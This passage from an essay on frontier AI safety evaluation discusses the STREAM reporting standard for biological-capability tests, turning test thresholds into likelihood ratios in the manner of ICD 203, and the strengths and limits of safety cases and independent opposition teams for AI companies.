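None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which concrete results would have changed the conclusion. The last omission matters most for a threshold, and Anthropic's separate cut-offs for each test did not fix it.

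### What better reporting can't fix

STREAM gives outsiders better information about the evidence, and following it takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they provide a three-page template. But they are clear that STREAM measures reporting and not safety, so a company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a useless test.

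The scored criteria are also narrow in scope. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The criteria don't cover the planning trial or the expert red-teaming of Claude Opus 4, which gave Anthropic more information than most of its benchmarks did.

Scoring also takes judgement. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and all three researchers then settled any differences by discussion or, in a few cases, by a vote. All three had also helped write the standard. They sent their scores to the companies for comment and accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the scores.

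Safety concerns limit how much companies can publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* reserves material such as fully specified threat models and in-depth methods for trusted networks. Independent bodies could check some of this material. SecureBio, for example, assesses models before release and has published its own reports, separately from the developers. But it wrote the virology test, so another organization should check how well that test works.

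STREAM would work well as the description of sources in an ICD 203 record. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to say in advance which scores would be strong evidence for or against an ability, whereas ICD 203 calls for a likelihood. A company can convert one into the other. In a sample entry from STREAM, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models with the ability and 50% of models without it would score below 60%.

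Low score: 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1

High score: 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

These are likelihood ratios, like the one for the experts' finding in the worked determination. If the company starts with a probability of 50%, a low score cuts it to about 9%, but a high score raises it only to about 66%.

### Safety cases

A company with good tests still has to explain why they support its conclusion. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mentioned safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates.

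One of these templates, for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, includes the claim that the system poses no risk of a *novel* attack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template places evidence directly under this claim, with no argument to connect them. The argument would have to explain why a model that fails the chosen tests would also fail in the real world. It might need separate claims that the tests cover the important kinds of attack, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that criminals won't soon have better tools for using it. Anthropic left out the same step when it drew a conclusion about Opus 4 from its test results.

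Established industries also assess their confidence in a safety case, and Pistillo wants AI companies' safeguards to depend on that confidence. If the case needs all three claims and the company gives each a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is somewhere between 70% and 90%, depending on how far they tend to fail together. If they are independent, it is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

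To reach 99% with three independent claims, the company would need about 99.7% for each. Few tests of AI models could support that figure. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the case needs a fourth claim nobody thought of.

Zach Stein-Perlman explains in an essay on the forum LessWrong that a company can argue either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the model is safe even if it has the ability. In biology, the leading companies moved towards the second argument in 2025. A vague threshold matters less under that argument, because the company relies on its safeguards instead of on being below the threshold. Anthropic, for instance, would have had to claim that its biological filters covered all the traffic that needed them. Someone checking that claim might have noticed sooner that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations.

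Safety cases take a lot of work to do properly. Engineers start them early in development and update them until the system goes out of use, and the documents are sometimes very long. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly written about release, when the developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because test flights succeed. A case written only at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made.

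Safety cases compete with the intelligence standards because someone writing a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, while an analyst following ICD 203 has to give serious attention to the possibility that it isn't. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, has considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

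I think AI companies need some form of opposition to their safety cases because they have a conflict of interest. A separate team could do this without having to write a second essay arguing the other side. It could take each claim in the safety case and state how likely it is to be false and how good the evidence is, as ICD 203 would require. If the team's figures implied a 73% chance that the whole case holds, and the company had promised 99%, the company would have to add safeguards or find better evidence.
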